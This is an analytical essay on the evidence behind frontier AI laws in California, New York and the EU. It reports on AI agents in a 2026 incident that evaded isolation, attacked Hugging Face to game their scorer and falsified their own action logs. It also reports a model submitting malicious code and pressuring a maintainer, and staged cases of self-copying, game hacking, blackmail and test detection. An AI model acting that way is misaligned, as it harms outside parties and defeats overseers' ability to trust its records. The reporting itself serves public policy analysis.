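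In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial of AI assistance for novices in biology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They spent eight weeks working alone in a fully equipped laboratory, using a harmless virus, on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

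Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence that the models made no difference.

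It may also be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes what researchers at SecureBio and RAND learned from the volunteers' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The first analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for one task, but only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method. Of those 29, 12 succeeded. This success rate probably makes the bench work look easier than it is, because the people who planned correctly may also have been the most careful. The models had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

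AI helps novices much more on tasks they can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices. Ten without a science background answered written questions over two months, and 47 with science training did programming tasks. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, according to a list of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Trials in 2024 had found no significant improvement from AI. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review, called the research early and often speculative, and concluded that the models available then posed no immediate risk.

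A lone attacker needs both a plan and the skill to carry it out, so the laboratory result is the more reassuring one about novices. It is less reassuring about trained biologists, who already have the laboratory skills and can tell when a model is wrong. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

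### Compared with what?

A rule on AI models can reduce only the marginal risk, so the comparison group matters as much as the result. Active Site compared AI with the internet, but the AI developer Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices used one of the two models to plan how to reconstruct a virus. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one outlier had a large influence. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Twenty people are too few to establish that, and a comparison of two models cannot show whether either is better than the internet.

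Reflection's baseline makes sense for a decision about one release, because withholding Beam prevents very little if an attacker can already use an equally good model. But the baseline rises with every release. As an invented example, if 5 percent of novices succeed using the internet alone and each new model raises that rate by two percentage points, 15 percent succeed after five releases. That is triple the original rate, yet every developer can truthfully say that its own model added only two points. Ethyl Corporation made a similar argument about lead from exhaust, and the D.C. Circuit rejected it.

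| Trial | People | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack planning, 2024 | 15 teams | Internet | No significant uplift |
| Claude 3, 2024 | 30 experts | Internet | No significant uplift |
| Laboratory work, 2025 | 153 novices | Internet | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Computer tasks, 2026 | 57 novices | Internet | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Beam, 2026 | 20 novices | Kimi K3 | No significant difference |

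A legislature writing a rule for all developers should probably care most about the comparison with the internet, since the rule could affect the whole increase over that baseline. The comparison with existing models fits a rule binding only one developer or one country. None of these trials measures the risk of a cyberattack, or of a model causing harm without being asked.

### What developers report about their own models

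Developers usually publish test results with their major models. They can test versions the public never sees, including ones without safeguards. In one of Anthropic's trials, plans scored 2.53 times as high when people had Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high when they had the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, saying it could not rule out that the model needed them. In a 2026 Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, but graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

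A company that reports danger in its own product invites regulation, so these results deserve more weight than a developer's finding of no risk. Some critics suspect developers of exaggerating danger to advertise how powerful their models are. Exaggerating is harder in a trial with a control group than in a press statement, but outsiders rarely see the raw data.

The tests also have to fit a commercial schedule, which often leaves developers only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. By the time a careful trial is published, its results describe older models.

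Developers have therefore relied on written tests, which have become less useful as models improve. When models scored below experts, their low scores were a fairly good reason to think they could not help much. Models now beat experts on most biology tests, but a high score is a poor guide to whether they can help, as the laboratory trial suggests. The scores therefore can neither reassure lawmakers nor prove a danger. Fattahi also notes that models are learning to tell safety tests from ordinary use. A model that behaved well only during tests would still have a reassuring safety record.

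### Forecasts of an epidemic

Forecasts try to estimate the overall probability of a catastrophe, whereas trials measure single steps towards one. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They mainly asked how likely humans were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change under 13 assumptions about what AI could do, and under various safeguards.

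The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers. The right-hand column applies the break-even method to a law that costs $500 million a year and an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, counting each death, anywhere in the world, as a $14.2 million loss.

| Assumption | Median probability for 2028 | Share of the risk the law must remove |
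|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 12% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% | 2.8% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% | 9% |

The safeguards were frontier models that stay under their developers' control and resist attempts to trick them, and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Cutting the probability from 1.25 to 0.4 percent would be worth about $12 billion a year at the same value per death, though part of that benefit would come from DNA screening. The scenario also assumes that half of non-experts can make influenza, but only about one in twenty of Active Site's volunteers with AI finished three simpler tasks.

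The forecasters underestimated AI in one of the two predictions tested so far and overestimated it in the other. Most expected AI not to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. The institute then asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the result of Active Site's trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27 percent of novices with AI to finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists expected 40 percent and superforecasters 16 percent, though the groups were too small to be sure that one was more accurate than another.

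The same 77 people estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. At 1 percent, the $500 million law's benefits would equal its cost if it removed 3.5 percent of the risk. At 0.005 percent, removing the risk entirely would be worth only about $71 million a year. Forecasters in the middle half of the panel would therefore disagree about whether to pass the law.

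Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2 percent, and the range of answers narrowed. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent succeeded without it, the forecasters put the risk at 0.7 percent. Their answer suggests that they treat laboratory skill as only one of several barriers, and gives lawmakers a rough idea of how much a new trial result should change their minds.

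The two surveys are hard to reconcile. The first panel thought the yearly risk would rise fivefold, to 1.5 percent, once AI matched the virologists. AI had already done so when the second panel estimated the risk at 0.3 percent. Different people answered, and some may not have known about o3, but a legislature that took 1.5 percent as the current risk would have been using a figure five times the second panel's. RAND's analysis of DNA screening used another panel, which also estimated 1.5 percent, but for an event as harmful as Covid-19.

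*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the record of a workshop, describes estimating AI risk as an unsolved problem. Participants thought that subject experts give the most valid estimates but are scarce, and they were unsure whether superforecasters could judge how much AI helps with a given step of a cyberattack. They also discussed using AI models to imitate experts. Some of these models' estimates closely track those of human experts, but this is weak evidence of accuracy when the human experts disagree and there are no real catastrophes to check the estimates against.

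### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in 2024 that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster can base an estimate on similar past events, a tested theory of how the event would happen, or judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI has no similar past events and no tested theory. That leaves only judgment, and nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting events that almost never happen. They also argue that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

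Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replied in Lawfare. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, objects that this principle would strike down a large share of existing law, and that governments have long regulated risks they could only estimate roughly, including climate change and pandemics. Tokson also denies that extinction by AI has no precedents. It would take several steps, and each has some:

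- People would have to build an AI more capable than humans in general. Machines already surpass people in narrow areas such as chess.
- Its goals would have to conflict with human interests. One system, trained to sort data quickly, deleted the data.
- It would have to displace humanity. Humans have driven other species extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

A forecaster can estimate each of the three steps and multiply the estimates. This answers the claim that the numbers have no basis, but it does not make them precise. If each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the product could lie anywhere in a 729-fold range. The precedents are also weaker for the later steps, since there are many examples of machines that pursued the wrong goal, but an invasive species is a distant analogy for software.

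Tokson also relies on a survey in which a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. In the best-known survey of that period, by the research group AI Impacts, the share who did so was between 38 and 51 percent depending on how the question was worded, so at most one version had a majority.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is most convincing against a law justified mainly by the risk of extinction. It is weaker against a law on AI-assisted epidemics, because epidemics and laboratory accidents are on record and researchers can run trials on some of the steps. But some 2028 outbreak forecasts are above the break-even point for a $500 million law and others are below it, so the law's cost matters a great deal. A reporting duty that costs $20 million a year would break even if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 71,000. Even at the low end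 of the middle half of the forecasts, it could do that by removing a little over a quarter of the risk.

### The break-ins of 2026

Until 2026, most evidence that AI systems might cause harm on their own initiative came from staged experiments. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organizations, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident.

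METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their assignment. Some also worked out how to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated contained small falsifications.

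This incident is strong evidence that capable agents can cooperate, get past the limits their developer set and attack an outsider without instructions to do so. It is a precursor to a kind of catastrophe that previously had no precedent. Whether such behavior could lead to mass casualties remains a matter of judgment, since the agents were trying to get a passing score and showed no sign of trying to hurt anyone. The falsified records also weaken other evidence, because developers and regulators rely on such transcripts to see what a model did during a test.

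METR's investigation did not cover a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. There was so much material that the team relied heavily on AI agents to read it, though it called them often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Its staff wrote that they knew a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. The public has these findings because OpenAI agreed to give METR access.

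Other organizations disclosed failures that autumn. In October, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a July test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and turned off safeguards against hacking, and it said no harm resulted. The same month, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction, and called the effects minimal. These cases make it hard to blame the July break-in on one careless company, but most of them happened during tests or inside the companies, so they are weaker evidence of how models behave with ordinary customers.

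On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI tested its technology without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (Deccan Chronicle, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That reply may help OpenAI in court, but it also suggests that the danger is common to the industry.

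California's complaint contains allegations, and hindsight makes a break-in look more foreseeable. Even a ruling for the state would show only that OpenAI should have expected an intrusion, not a catastrophe. Attorney General Rob Bonta also called the attack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times. Nuclear regulators could rank accident precursors by how close each had come to melting a reactor core, because they had a model of how a reactor fails. Nobody has a comparable model for AI agents, so lawmakers cannot yet use the count of 80 to estimate the probability of a disaster.

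### Does the Binance theft count?

No AI incident has killed many people, but it is less certain that none has caused catastrophic financial loss. On October 29, 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency within minutes from Binance, the largest crypto exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean operation known as TraderTraitor, according to *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (Condon, 2026), although President Trump said it was too early to be sure. Futurism reported in November that Binance's own investigation had found that the thieves prepared for months, using sham job interviews among other methods, and hijacked an AI tool.

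Frontier AI laws in the United States typically count a theft as catastrophic only if the loss exceeds $1 billion and a frontier model contributed materially. California's law also requires that the model engaged in certain conduct, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

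The theft easily meets the size threshold. Binance promised to reimburse customers in full, but it would then bear the loss itself. Investigators would have to establish whether the tool ran on a frontier model.

It is harder to say whether the tool contributed materially. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Condon notes that the same group stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The group could evidently steal on this scale by other means, which suggests that the tool added little risk. But a tool can contribute materially to a theft that might have succeeded without it.

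The case probably fails the conduct test. People planned and directed the theft, so the model did not act without human oversight. A lawyer could argue that the tool escaped its user's control because Binance lost control of it, but the thieves took that control, and the model did not break free by itself. Under the usual wording, then, the theft probably doesn't count, and the claim that no frontier model has caused a catastrophe still holds. If the definition required only a billion-dollar loss in which a frontier model played some part, the claim might already be false.

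The case also shows that billion-dollar thefts by computer have happened before. Two in two years is a small number, but analysts can start to count them, and a law costing $500 million a year would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of a $6.3 billion theft by about 8 percentage points. Analysts still can't tell what share of those thefts depends on AI. They would also have to decide whether to count a theft as a loss, because standard cost-benefit analysis treats money that changes hands as no net loss. Few would apply that rule here, since Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that US agencies regard stolen cryptocurrency as a major source of money for North Korea's weapons programs.

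## What evidence did lawmakers rely on when they passed or vetoed frontier AI laws?

California's legislature passed the first major American bill against catastrophic AI harm in August 2024, about a year before Active Site's laboratory trial and two years before the OpenAI break-ins. Legislators had little evidence beyond expert warnings, and the governor vetoed the bill. A year later, the legislature had better evidence and passed a much milder law, which he signed.

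### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the 2024 bill, SB 1047. It mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), part of an online collection of AI laws, a "critical harm" was any of the following, if a covered model caused or materially enabled it:

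- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

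The bill did not define how many deaths counted as mass casualties. It excluded harms that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find without such a model, which limited it roughly to the risk that these models add.

A developer would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and assess before release whether the model could cause a critical harm. It could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general, who could have asked a court for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for any later violation. For a newly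 trained model, those maximum fines would have exceeded $10 million and $30 million.

Legislators addressed the danger in one sentence of the bill's findings, writing that future AI "may also have the potential" to help people create weapons of mass destruction. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) relied mostly on statements of concern to support the bill in its analysis. It quoted a letter from current and former OpenAI employees, a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and a one-sentence statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that rules would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms.

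These statements show that informed people were worried, including some whose companies the bill would regulate. They include no experimental results or probability estimates. The committee acknowledged that the bill dealt with models "not yet known to exist". The largest models at the time had used about a tenth of the computing power in the bill's threshold, and the committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. It accepted that models above the threshold might be harmless, so it amended the bill to let state regulators change the threshold starting in 2027.

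The committee's analysis did not estimate the bill's costs or benefits, but opponents supplied figures on its potential costs. CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024), published by the business group that led the opposition, reported a prediction by the consulting firm Encina Advisors that substantial parts of California's AI-related industries would close or leave. Encina Advisors (2024) counted 111,259 jobs and $24 billion in yearly wages in one such industry, which generated about $1.86 billion in state income tax.

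Those figures measure the size of an industry, so they would equal the cost of the bill only if everyone in the industry left. The industry code also includes many laboratories that will never train a frontier model, because it covers research and development across the physical, engineering and life sciences. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much the bill would have cost.

### Lofgren's objection

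In a letter dated August 7, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, asked Wiener to set the bill aside for further study (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley, wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties, but ample evidence that AI was already causing discrimination and spreading misinformation.

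Lofgren cited a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who found too little research to measure the marginal risk of openly released models. A lack of research is a good reason to doubt confident claims of danger, but it does not show that the danger is small.

Lofgren also argued that developers could not be sure they were complying, because no standardized tests existed for whether a model could cause a critical harm. This was probably the stronger objection, since a duty to test removes little risk if the tests are unreliable. It has also held up fairly well, as developers' written tests still cannot establish whether a model is dangerous.

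Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). The senator pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named help with weapons as a potential threat from their models, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, listed it as an area of concern. Wiener also cited press reports about national security experts, one of whom had tested a model intensively and thought such tools had gone from useless to quite good within a year. Wiener argued that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything.

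Lofgren was right about the experiments available that summer, since the controlled trials of 2024 had found no significant uplift. Wiener's evidence was a better guide to where AI capabilities were heading. Within nine months, o3 outscored most expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

*Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, called the harms "entirely theoretical". *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) supported the bill and called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation".

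### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he wrote that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

Newsom did not specify how much evidence would be enough. In his veto message, he called for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, which suggests he wanted evidence of where the technology is heading, not proof that it has already killed people. His standard may therefore have been closer to Wiener's than to Lofgren's.

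Much of Newsom's veto message concerns which models SB 1047 covered. He objected that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. The first objection is a fair criticism of any threshold based on computing power. The second applies better to harms such as discrimination in hiring or lending than to the harms in SB 1047, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask a general-purpose chatbot at home.

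Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). All three wanted the law to have an empirical basis, but Lofgren meant demonstrated harm, Newsom seems to have meant measured trends, and Wiener was willing to count the judgment of experts and developers.

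### The expert report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a working group to advise the state. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025. It took no position on any bill but gave its view of what should count as evidence.

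They wrote that evidence-based policymaking "incorporates not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis". In medicine, officials can often insist on randomized trials because the science is mature. The science of AI is not, so Bommasani and colleagues would also accept:

- comparisons with historical cases
- modeling and simulation
- adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave

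The California Report on Frontier AI Policy argues that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. That is true, but lawmakers face a harder problem with AI. Physicists could calculate an explosion from a tested theory, though even they could not calculate the chance of a reactor accident. Nobody has a comparable theory of what an AI model will do. Simulation and testing can show that a harm is possible and perhaps how bad it would be, but they are much less useful for estimating how likely it is.

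Bommasani and colleagues discuss tobacco companies that suppressed research on smoking and energy companies whose internal documents recorded the risks of climate change, though they caution that AI companies may have different motives. These historical cases support making companies disclose what they know. They cannot show how often early fears prove correct, because the danger was real in both. Recombinant DNA would be a harder test of the same reasoning, because the feared epidemic never came.

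One way to divide AI risks, following the first International AI Safety Report, is by the strength of the evidence. There is clear evidence of harm from scams, fake sexual images, bias and privacy violations. For AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, the evidence is "unclear but growing", and experts who look at the same evidence expect serious harm anywhere from a few months to decades away.

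Much of the growth in evidence had come since the veto. In February 2025 OpenAI rated the risk from its latest system as medium for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. Researchers had also found more cases of models exploiting loopholes in their instructions or detecting that they were being tested. The developers' findings are useful, but each company chose its own tests and thresholds, so a legislature could not easily compare or check the results.

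Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the evidence on catastrophic risks was inconclusive, and that this was a reason to adopt policies that generate more evidence. They recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protections, testing by outsiders and an incident reporting system. Their conclusion was more modest than Wiener's in 2024 and is easier to defend, because a duty to disclose can be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small.

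### California's SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put much of the report into law. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's central definition. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The definition also includes a conduct test, which the Binance theft probably fails. The model must give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

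A risk can be foreseeable even if the harm has never happened, so the definition covers unprecedented harms. The law does not define "foreseeable" or "material" or set a minimum probability. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, so in practice the companies will be the first to interpret the standard.

The definition excludes risks from information that is available in substantially similar form from any source "other than a foundation model". A developer may argue that its model adds nothing to what people can find on the internet, but it may not defend the model by arguing that a rival's is equally dangerous. The baseline for comparison therefore does not rise with every new release.

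### What the SB 53 file contains

In their findings, legislators recorded only that "there is concern" that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. They were more definite about what developers disclosed, finding that large developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The legislature could check that finding by reading the companies' websites, and the finding supports a disclosure law without any estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

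The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) still asked whether there was "an evidentiary basis" for believing that a frontier model could cause such harms, and went through them one at a time. Compared with its 2024 analysis, the committee cited many more experiments:

- **Biological weapons.** Students at MIT used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and the chatbots gave them detailed protocols.
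- **Chemical weapons.** Researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it proposed 40,000 possible chemical warfare agents.
- **Loss of control.** In staged tests, one model tried to copy itself over its replacement, others hacked a chess program they were losing to, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer.

Each result shows that part of a path to catastrophe exists, but none measures how much AI adds to the risk or how likely an attempt is to succeed. The MIT exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, and the students made nothing. Turning a list of toxic molecules into a weapon would take many more steps. The committee acknowledged that experts disagreed about rogue AI partly because the body of evidence was "small, albeit growing."

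The official cost estimates covered only state spending. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) expected an earlier version of the bill to cost the Department of Justice about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants. It expected planning for the bill's proposed public computing cluster to cost about $2.5 million. The committee did not estimate what companies would pay or what harm the bill would prevent. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated the committee's figures before the final vote.

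SB 53's sponsors argued that its duties were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. If so, the law's costs and benefits are both small, just as the benefit of the rear-camera rule shrank because manufacturers were already installing cameras. SB 53 mainly makes a difference when a company would otherwise drop its safety plan, ignore it or misdescribe it.

Lawmakers could easily have done a break-even calculation. Suppose ten large developers each spend $2 million a year on compliance, an invented figure, and the state spends another $2 million. The $22 million total would be worth paying if the law lowered the yearly chance of a 50-death event by about 3 percentage points, or the chance of a million-death event by 1 in 645,000. Three percentage points is a lot to expect from a disclosure law, but the reduction needed for the larger event is small enough that many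 people who doubt the danger could accept it.

### What SB 53 requires

Large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

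The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models or let any official halt one, so it needs no standard for intervening. Legislators also weakened the bill before passing it. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million, and removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers.

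The most important change for evidence was that legislators narrowed several categories of critical safety incident to those that had caused harm. In the final law, theft of a model or loss of control counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has already come about. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

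The only category that can cover a precursor event is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified some records in July 2026 during a test of hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that the incident qualified. But Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and that Wiener called this a mistake.

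SB 1047 would have fitted the break-in better. It would have required a report when a model acted on its own "other than at the request of a user" and the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 is weaker as a way to gather evidence, because under it California will mostly hear about AI failures after someone has been injured. Reactor regulators, by contrast, learned from thousands of reports of small failures.

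The Office of Emergency Services must report yearly on the incidents it reviews, starting January 1, 2027. The first report may list few incidents or none, which opponents of further regulation could mistake for evidence of safety. The Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, so nobody is required to revisit the definition of an incident.

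Pressure to strengthen the law grew after the break-in. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On November 18 the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Newsom had vetoed a bill with mandatory safeguards two years earlier, when no AI agent was known to have attacked an outside company on its own.

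### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, a few days before the California report came out. The bill, which resembled SB 1047, defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled through a weapon of mass destruction or largely autonomous criminal conduct. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

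Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version drops the ban on deployment and largely adopts California's approach, including its definition of catastrophic risk. Unlike California's law, it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them, and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

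Hochul presented the law as building on California's. The drafters thus lowered the threshold from 100 casualties to just over 50 mainly to match California, and probably not because of new evidence about what size of disaster matters. Using the same definitions is sensible, since developers would otherwise have to follow two sets. But New York has also adopted California's judgments about the evidence, including any mistakes in them.

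Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws of all three states as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's early decisions will therefore matter elsewhere, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how the state is carrying out SB 53. Singer and Cuéllar, who had worked on the California report, helped write the study.

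### The EU's rules on systemic risk

The European Commission published an impact assessment with its AI Act proposal in April 2021, as it normally does for major proposals. The assessment dealt mainly with AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and the European Parliament and the governments of member countries added such rules while negotiating the final text in 2023.

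The 2021 impact assessment for the EU's AI Act did not estimate the costs or benefits of the rules on the most powerful models. The EU's institutions have agreed that the Parliament and the Council should assess the effects of their own substantial amendments when they consider it appropriate, but neither appears to have published such an assessment for the Act. The Act regulates frontier models more strictly than SB 53 does, but has no more of an official estimate of its benefits.

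The Act targets "systemic risk", which it defines without setting a minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage. The risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Like California's definition, this covers harms that have never happened, but it is much broader. A voluntary 2025 code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, narrows the focus to four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

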